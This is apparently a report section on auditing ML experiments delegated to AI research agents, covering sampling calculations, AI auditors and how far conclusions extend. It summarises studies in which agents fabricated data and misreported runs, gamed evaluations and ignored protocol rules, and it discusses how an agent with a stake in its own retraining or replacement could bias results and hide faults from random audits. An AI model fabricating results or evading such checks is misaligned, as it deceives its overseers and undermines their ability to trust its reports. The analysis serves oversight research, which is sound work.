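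*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven newer models in 33 situations where the only honest response was to admit that the task was impossible. Human annotators found outright misconduct in 36 of 231 runs (16%) and flawed work in a further 19%. When the data file was empty, all seven models generated synthetic data and wrote a report anyway, though some disclosed this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows from a file that contained only column headings. These rates, like the cheating rates on impossible coding tasks, do not carry over to ordinary sweeps. But the Sonnet example shows why the team should rely on records from the scheduler and the file system rather than on the agent's account.

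Removing explicit pressure to finish from the task wording reduced undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, although the models generated synthetic data as often as before. The protocol should therefore state that an unfinished run with an honest explanation is an acceptable result.

The largest recent follow-up is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which nine agents each attempted 15 open problems in computational science, under conditions set by scientists who work on those problems. Of the 135 papers, 114 (84%) failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none. A paper failed if it broke any one of the integrity conditions, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the paper contained invented results.

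In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper gave a model's score as 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, and the best match was a configuration setting. Simply searching the files for each value would have accepted 87% to 95% of such misplaced numbers.

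Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the results file. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct. But most of the numbers it could not certify were also correct, so a missing certificate is only a reason to check the number. The team can avoid much of this checking by requiring a run identifier next to every number in the report.

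### How many runs to check

Nobody wants to read 100 logs closely. If a share *f* of the runs is faulty and the team checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty run is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a fifth of the runs are faulty, ten checks will find at least one of them 89% of the time. If only 2.4% are faulty, which is the share of methods that Anthropic's monitor flagged in its August study, 50 checks will find one only 70% of the time. (In a sweep of 100 runs, the chances are slightly higher because the team never picks the same run twice.)

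The formula assumes that whoever checks a faulty run recognises the fault. If they recognise only half of the faults, the two chances drop to 65% and 45%. Even with perfect recognition, finding no faults in ten checked runs only rules out fault rates above 26%, at 95% confidence.

Random checks are a poor defence against a rare fault that raises the score, because the sweep selects for high scores. Suppose one of the method's 40 runs accidentally trained on the validation prompts, which adds 5 points to its validation score. If the other 39 configurations are equally good and average 60, the best of them will reach about 62 by chance. The faulty run will score about 65 and get the top score about 99% of the time, but a random check of ten runs would miss it three times in four.

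Fresh seeds would not remove the fault if the final runs used the same code. The held-out test set would expose it, because training on validation prompts should help much less there. The test set would not expose extra training steps, which can also raise the test score. The team should therefore always check the winners on both sides and use the random sample to judge the rest of the sweep. Checking one run may be enough to reveal a bug that all the runs share.

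### What AI auditors catch

An AI auditor can read every log, so if it is reliable, there is less need to sample. Dong (2026) built a tool that combines fixed checks with an AI auditor and tested it in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. One study used 74 sets of files, each containing a small scientific program, its log, its results and a report. Dong planted a fault in a copy of each set. In 49 copies, the files contradicted one another, and the fixed checks, which trace each reported number to its source, caught all 49. In the other 25, the same wrong value appeared in the log, the results and the report, and the fixed checks caught none.

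The AI auditor caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the correct value from the code, although two of its findings rested on wrong calculations. It also flagged 12 of the 74 original sets, and eight of these flags were right because Dong's supposedly clean files contained real defects. The result probably won't extend to training runs, because no auditor can work out a model's score after 10,000 training steps by reading the code. The team has to rerun the code to check it.

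AI auditors did worse on other material. When Dong gave an auditor general-purpose programs that had passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones, it caught 11% of them in a single reading. Eight readings caught 30%, with false alarms on 16% of the correct programs. On scientific code, describing the task more narrowly cut false alarms from 69% to 36%, but the auditor also flagged fewer of the faulty programs, 73% instead of 88%. In small data tables, the auditor spotted some columns with mixed units but missed all 20 cases of duplicated rows, which a short program can find.

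Dong also looked at 57 faulty general-purpose programs that auditors from three model families had all missed. Two AI raters judged that the specification did not settle the behaviour required by the hidden tests in 44 of them. If the same holds for experiments, a precise protocol also improves the audit.

The organisation of the records matters too. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from each of three research agents and falsified 25 of them. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the well-ordered records of the team's own system and 0.268 with the report alone, on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct. In a coding agent's less orderly files, all three auditors missed that someone had deleted the report's warning that the agent had used the same validation set to choose and evaluate the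 model. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the full records and an AI audit agent, and found an average of 3.5 each. The gap is large enough to take seriously, though the groups were tiny and the test doesn't separate the effect of the records from that of the agent.

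### Errors the auditor may share with the agent

An auditor built on the same model as the agent may accept the same mistakes. *Into the Unknown* used GPT-6 Astra as the judge, and the agent with the most passes ran on the same model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude ranked the groups of developers in the same order, which counts against simple favouritism, but it passed twice as many papers. A pass rate therefore depends heavily on which model judges.

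*Automating ML for Science* reports closer agreement. Auditors from three model families all caught five known cases of evaluation gaming, and none of them flagged any of 40 other runs. This makes bias towards a model's own family less of a concern, but the auditors would also agree if they all missed the same fault.

Dong found that when a model audited scientific code it had written itself, it caught a smaller share of the faulty programs than another company's model did, by 47 percentage points. But it also wrongly flagged fewer correct programs, and the two models differed in more than their developer, so shared blind spots are only one possible reason for the gap. Using a different company's model is still a sensible precaution, especially for a group that relies on one auditor for all its studies.

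The team can test its auditor by copying the records of 20 sound runs and planting a fault in each of ten copies, such as a shortened training run, a missing seed or a score from the wrong configuration. The share of planted faults that the auditor finds is a rough estimate of the recognition rate in the sampling calculation, and its false alarms on the other ten copies show how much human time it will waste.

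### What an audit costs

Machine time is a small part of the effort of checking. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents took 1,943 hours to produce the 135 papers, about 14 hours each, and the judge took 63 hours to evaluate them, about 28 minutes each. In the team's audit, ten reruns would add a tenth to the computing bill.

Human time is harder to save. Suppose that launching, watching and recording one run by hand takes 20 minutes, so 100 runs take about 33 hours. An audit might take two hours to compare the code, two to count the runs and recompute the numbers, four to read the two winning sweep runs and one final run from each side closely, and two and a half to check ten random runs. A program can compare the other 18 final runs with the two that someone has read. This totals 10.5 hours, about a third of the labour the agent saved. Checking all 100 runs for 15 minutes each would take 25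 hours, most of the time saved.

Delegation is more worthwhile for larger sweeps. For a given fault rate, the number of random checks the team needs hardly depends on the size of the sweep, so auditing 1,000 runs might take only a few hours more than auditing 100. But a full audit of an eight-run ablation would take longer than doing the work by hand. The team could still delegate it, but mainly to free someone's attention while the runs are in progress.

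## From a correct result to a warranted conclusion

Suppose the audit finds nothing wrong. The agent followed the protocol, the method averaged 66 and the baseline 60, and the reruns agree. The team now knows that, for one small model and one set of prompts, the method raised the share of answers the scoring script counts as safe by about six points. To conclude that the method makes small language models safer, the team has to assume that the script measures safety, that the gain holds for other models and prompts, and that it came only from the method's intended effect.

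### Whether the score measures the property

If the scoring script recognises safe answers by phrases such as "I can't help with that", the penalty on unsafe answers (component B) may teach the model to open with such a phrase and then answer the harmful request. The score would rise on every seed, and the held-out prompts would not expose the problem because the same script scores them.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe an agent-written study with this kind of fault. The agent trained language models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerful or technical writing, then measured the trait mainly by the share of each model's words that appeared on a list of words typical of it. A model that had picked up only the vocabulary would score well. David Africa, who reviewed the study, called the measure "weak and potentially circular".

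An agent can follow a protocol perfectly and still use a bad measure if the protocol specifies one. The team can check the scoring script by having people read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose they read 500 answers from each model and find that the script wrongly counted 7% of the method's answers and 2% of the baseline's as safe, but never counted a safe answer as unsafe. The corrected scores would be 59 for the method and 58 for the baseline, so the script's errors would account for five of the six points between them, give or take about 2.5. If the script had wrongly counted 7% of both models' answers as safe, the six-point gap would have remained, so a crude measure can be good enough for a comparison if its errors affect both sides equally.

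### Whether the effect holds elsewhere

The protocol's threshold of 0.9 points accounts for random variation between training runs, because the team trained ten seeds per side, but not for differences between models, because the team tested only one.

Suppose the method's true gain varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 4 points. The gains on two models will then typically differ by about √2 × 4, or 5.7 points. If the team knows only that one model gained 6 points, there is about a one-in-seven chance that the method makes the next model less safe. Yet the result for the first model is 13 standard errors above zero. Running more seeds would make that result more precise but wouldn't help the team predict the gain on the next model.

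The team could have divided the same 20 final runs among five models, with two seeds per side. Seed noise would still give the average gain a standard error of 0.45 points, and the team would also have seen how much the gain varies from model to model. Larger models take more compute to train and may need their own learning rates. But this is still a better use of the runs than ten seeds on one model if the team wants to make a claim about small language models in general.

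The second study in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment shows how much a change of data can affect a result. The agent built an alarm to warn when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. On artificial changes to the data, the alarm scored 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On real changes it scored 0.60, losing more than half its advantage over chance. Other agent-run searches have had mixed results. Autoresearch's changes sped up a deeper model, and several of Anthropic's safety methods worked on larger models. But another of Anthropic's methods gave no measurable gain on a production model, and small-scale replication reversed the Vision Transformer's advantage.

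Agents may not look for such limits unless someone asks them to. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, had agents design experiments to discover the laws of a simulated physical world. Agents that only optimised their results overfitted the data they already had, while an agent that also tracked which conditions it had not yet explored found a hidden law. This is a single worked example from researchers who advocate the approach, but a protocol can easily adopt the idea by reserving a few runs for the conditions in which the team thinks the method is most likely to fail.

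### What else could have produced it

A real gain can have a different cause from the one the researcher has in mind. In the study of traits, the agent's main claim was that adjusting a model's weights worked better than steering its internal activity as it runs. The claim did not hold once the agent gave both methods the same training budget. The agent deserves credit for running that comparison, but Africa pointed out that it still lacked another control, a model trained on ordinary instructions. Without that control, we can't tell which weight changes are specific to a trait and which result from any further training.

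In the team's case, the method may have taught the model to recognise harmful requests, or it may have made the model refuse more requests of every kind. Suppose the team considers these explanations equally likely. Ten more seeds would probably average about 66 under either explanation, so they would leave the odds unchanged. The team would learn more by testing the model on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. If the refusal rate on these requests has a 90% chance of staying level under the first explanation and a 10% chance under the second, then finding that it stays level moves the odds to nine to one in favour of the first.

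He and colleagues want research agents to value experiments in the same way, ranking a narrow experiment that separates two hypotheses above a surprising result that resolves nothing. An agent can run the test on harmless requests in about an hour, but someone has to suspect that the model refuses too much, and the protocol has to allow the test.

### Two agent-written papers and their reviewers

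In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agent had to make all of these choices itself. They gave it the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so it could not look up the answers. They then asked the papers' authors to grade its work. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its traits separately. For the other, the agent had to produce the alarm. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees, rented GPUs and access to the web.

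The agent did all the research engineering, including debugging GPU machines, running hundreds of experiments and typesetting the papers. People patched a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The literature reviews impressed the reviewers, who also noted that the agent's initial hypotheses resembled their own.

They nevertheless gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a reject and a strong reject. In the alarm study, the agent tried six approaches that used the model's internal workings and dropped them all within 14 hours. It then claimed that no signal from the internals could do better than methods that ignore them. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "proof by example". In the study of traits, the agent picked five traits by hand, and Africa noted that the results did not extend to ten.

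The papers failed because of their data, measures and conclusions, and apparently not because of false numbers. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the raw model calls and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Its helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

The agent's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims rather than redesigning the experiments. When it stopped work on each paper, it had spent less than half of its budget for model fees. A rerun of the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had many of the same faults, although that agent did find data with real changes.

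Two cases can't establish a success rate. Even if the questions were a random sample, two failures would rule out only success rates above about 78%, at 95% confidence. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. One member of the research team had co-written the original alarm paper, and the team discloses that some members have publicly doubted that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The agent had to submit a paper and had no option to report that it had found no answer. Kirgis and colleagues present the results as early evidence and plan to test more papers with newer models.

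The results are mildly encouraging for delegation under a protocol, because the agent did well at the work humans would delegate and badly at the choices they would keep. However, it acknowledged the rules on exploration time early in the run and later ignored them, a failing that carries over to sweeps.

### The UK AI Security Institute's argument

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the work divides so cleanly. They argue that even agents that don't intend to deceive anyone could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment of whether the next AI model is safe. Some of their argument's four premises apply to sweeps and ablations much better than others.

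A familiar objection to delegating this work is that apparently clear-cut tasks contain judgement calls. In *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, Pfau gives the example of an agent writing a new codebase, which has to decide what to plot and which patterns to flag. Such decisions are too common for anyone to double-check them all. In a sweep, the protocol can settle the choices that affect the score, so most of the remaining ones concern what the agent reports. These can still matter, for instance if the agent sees that the method has halved the length of the model's answers and doesn't mention it. An ablation involves more judgement, because someone has to choose a fair replacement for each component and decide which interactions to test.

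Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not expect. For example, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model it is testing by naming a file scheming_test.py. Sweeps have a similar bias, because selecting for high scores also selects for bugs that raise them. Ablations don't select a winner, but if the switch meant to turn off a component does nothing, the result is a believable effect of zero.

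Kirgis and colleagues found that AI and human reviewers caught many of the same faults, which is some evidence against this premise for current agents. But comparing the reviews cannot reveal faults that both groups missed.

The third premise is that agents with the same weights and training data make the same mistakes. Pfau argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different errors and criticise one another. If one model does most of the research in a field, that protection weakens. A shared error often does little damage within a single sweep or ablation. If it shifts the scores of the method and the baseline equally, it cancels out when the team subtracts one from the other. It is more dangerous when a team combines many studies.

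Finally, Bowkis and colleagues point out that later experiments and practical use expose mistakes in most fields, but with a powerful AI, a mistake might come to light only after deployment, when it could be catastrophic. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the institute's alignment team, says that the most direct tests are dangerous, while the safe ones rely on stand-ins that may not track what matters. Sweeps hardly face this problem. If the team picks a poor learning rate, its next model will be worse than it could have been, and someone can run another sweep.

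The argument is therefore weak for a sweep and somewhat stronger for an ablation. It is strongest when people combine many agent-run studies into a single judgement that a model is safe.

### A hundred studies that count as five

Suppose *n* studies estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is

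σ² / n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors were independent, it would be σ² / n. The correlated studies are therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 studies with a correlation of 0.2, that is

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 4.8

Ten such studies already provide as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and even a thousand provide slightly less than five would, because the equivalent number of independent studies can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here. If each study has a typical error of 1 point, a team that wrongly treats the 100 studies as independent will report a margin of error of 0.2 points when the true margin is 0.9.

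Using a wider variety of models helps more than running more studies. Suppose models from two companies run 50 studies each. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2 within each company's studies and 0.05 between the two groups, the 100 studies are worth about 7.5 independent ones. These correlations are only illustrative, and the real ones are hard to measure because they depend partly on errors that nobody has discovered.

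An average correlation can also hide a single assumption that all the results depend on. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and all find that a new model is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing its own aims. Say the risk of scheming was 50% beforehand, and a model that isn't scheming would pass every study. If the theory is right, a scheming model passes each study half the time, so it would pass all ten about once in a thousand times. The risk then falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass all ten studies. The risk then falls only to about 9%, and another 90 papers based on the same theory would barely lower it.

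### Replies to the argument

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about experimental work because he thinks much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. This argument is strong for sweeps, where a held-out score settles most disputes about which configuration did better, but weaker for disputes about what the score means.

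A score is an imperfect guide even to success. He and colleagues cite an analysis of agents in machine-learning competitions. The agents submitted the solution with the best cross-validation score, which was calculated on data available during the search. They would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had submitted the one with the best test score. Some of that gap is the winner's curse, but an agent's preferred solution is evidently not always its best.

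Another reply is that humans make mistakes too. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second round of review. Human review is therefore a low standard. But this reply doesn't answer Pfau's point about independence, because a thousand human researchers make a wider range of mistakes than a thousand copies of one model. People share biases too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, so the difference is one of degree, and its size is unknown.

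Agents also leave fuller records. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agent supplied a script that reproduced every result in its paper. Such records make it much easier to confirm an error, but someone must first suspect it and be willing to act on it. The word lists in the study of traits were visible, and the agent's AI reviewer had questioned them, yet they remained the main measure in the final paper.

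These replies largely succeed for a well-specified sweep. They succeed for an ablation if a person has checked the replacements and looked for rival explanations. They offer little support for a broad claim about safety, which depends on what the scores mean and how much the studies have in common.

### When the AI has a stake in the result

The argument so far assumes that the agent is indifferent to the result, and Bowkis and colleagues also set deliberate sabotage aside. But an AI might have a stake if, for example, its developer will use the result to decide whether to deploy, retrain or replace it.

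An agent with something to gain could make errors that lean in one direction. If each of 100 studies understates a risk by half a point, so does their average, however large the sample. Checks also become less reliable. Random sampling works best when faults occur regardless of where people inspect, but the agent could put them where people seldom look. It could also do honest work on any control experiment it recognised, so a good record on controls would be less reassuring.

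When an agent has a stake in the result, the team should treat its account as testimony from an interested party. People, or an unrelated system without the same stake, should choose the measure, score the outputs and rerun the decisive comparison from scratch. A safety test of the agent's own successor calls for this stricter approach, but the ordinary checks should be enough for a learning-rate sweep on an unrelated model, where the agent has little to gain.

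### What a followed protocol supports

When the conclusion is about a learning rate, a person mainly has to decide how far the result extends, whereas a conclusion about a model's safety is mostly judgement.

| Question | Conclusion the protocol supports | Judgement people still need to make |
|---|---|---|
| Which learning rate is best? | Of the rates tried, this one gave the highest average score for this model, dataset and length of training | Does the score matter in practice, and would a larger model or longer training change the ranking? |
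| What does a component contribute? | Replacing it in this way changed the score by this amount, with the other components as specified | Was the replacement fair, and could a side effect explain the change? |
| Does a published claim hold? | The effect did or did not appear in this version of the experiment, and the agent reproduced the known results | Does this version test the original claim, and would a failure reflect on the claim or on the attempt? |
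| Is the model safe? | The model gave fewer unsafe answers than the baseline on these tests | Do the tests cover the important dangers, would the model behave the same way elsewhere, which assumptions do the studies share, and how much risk is acceptable? |
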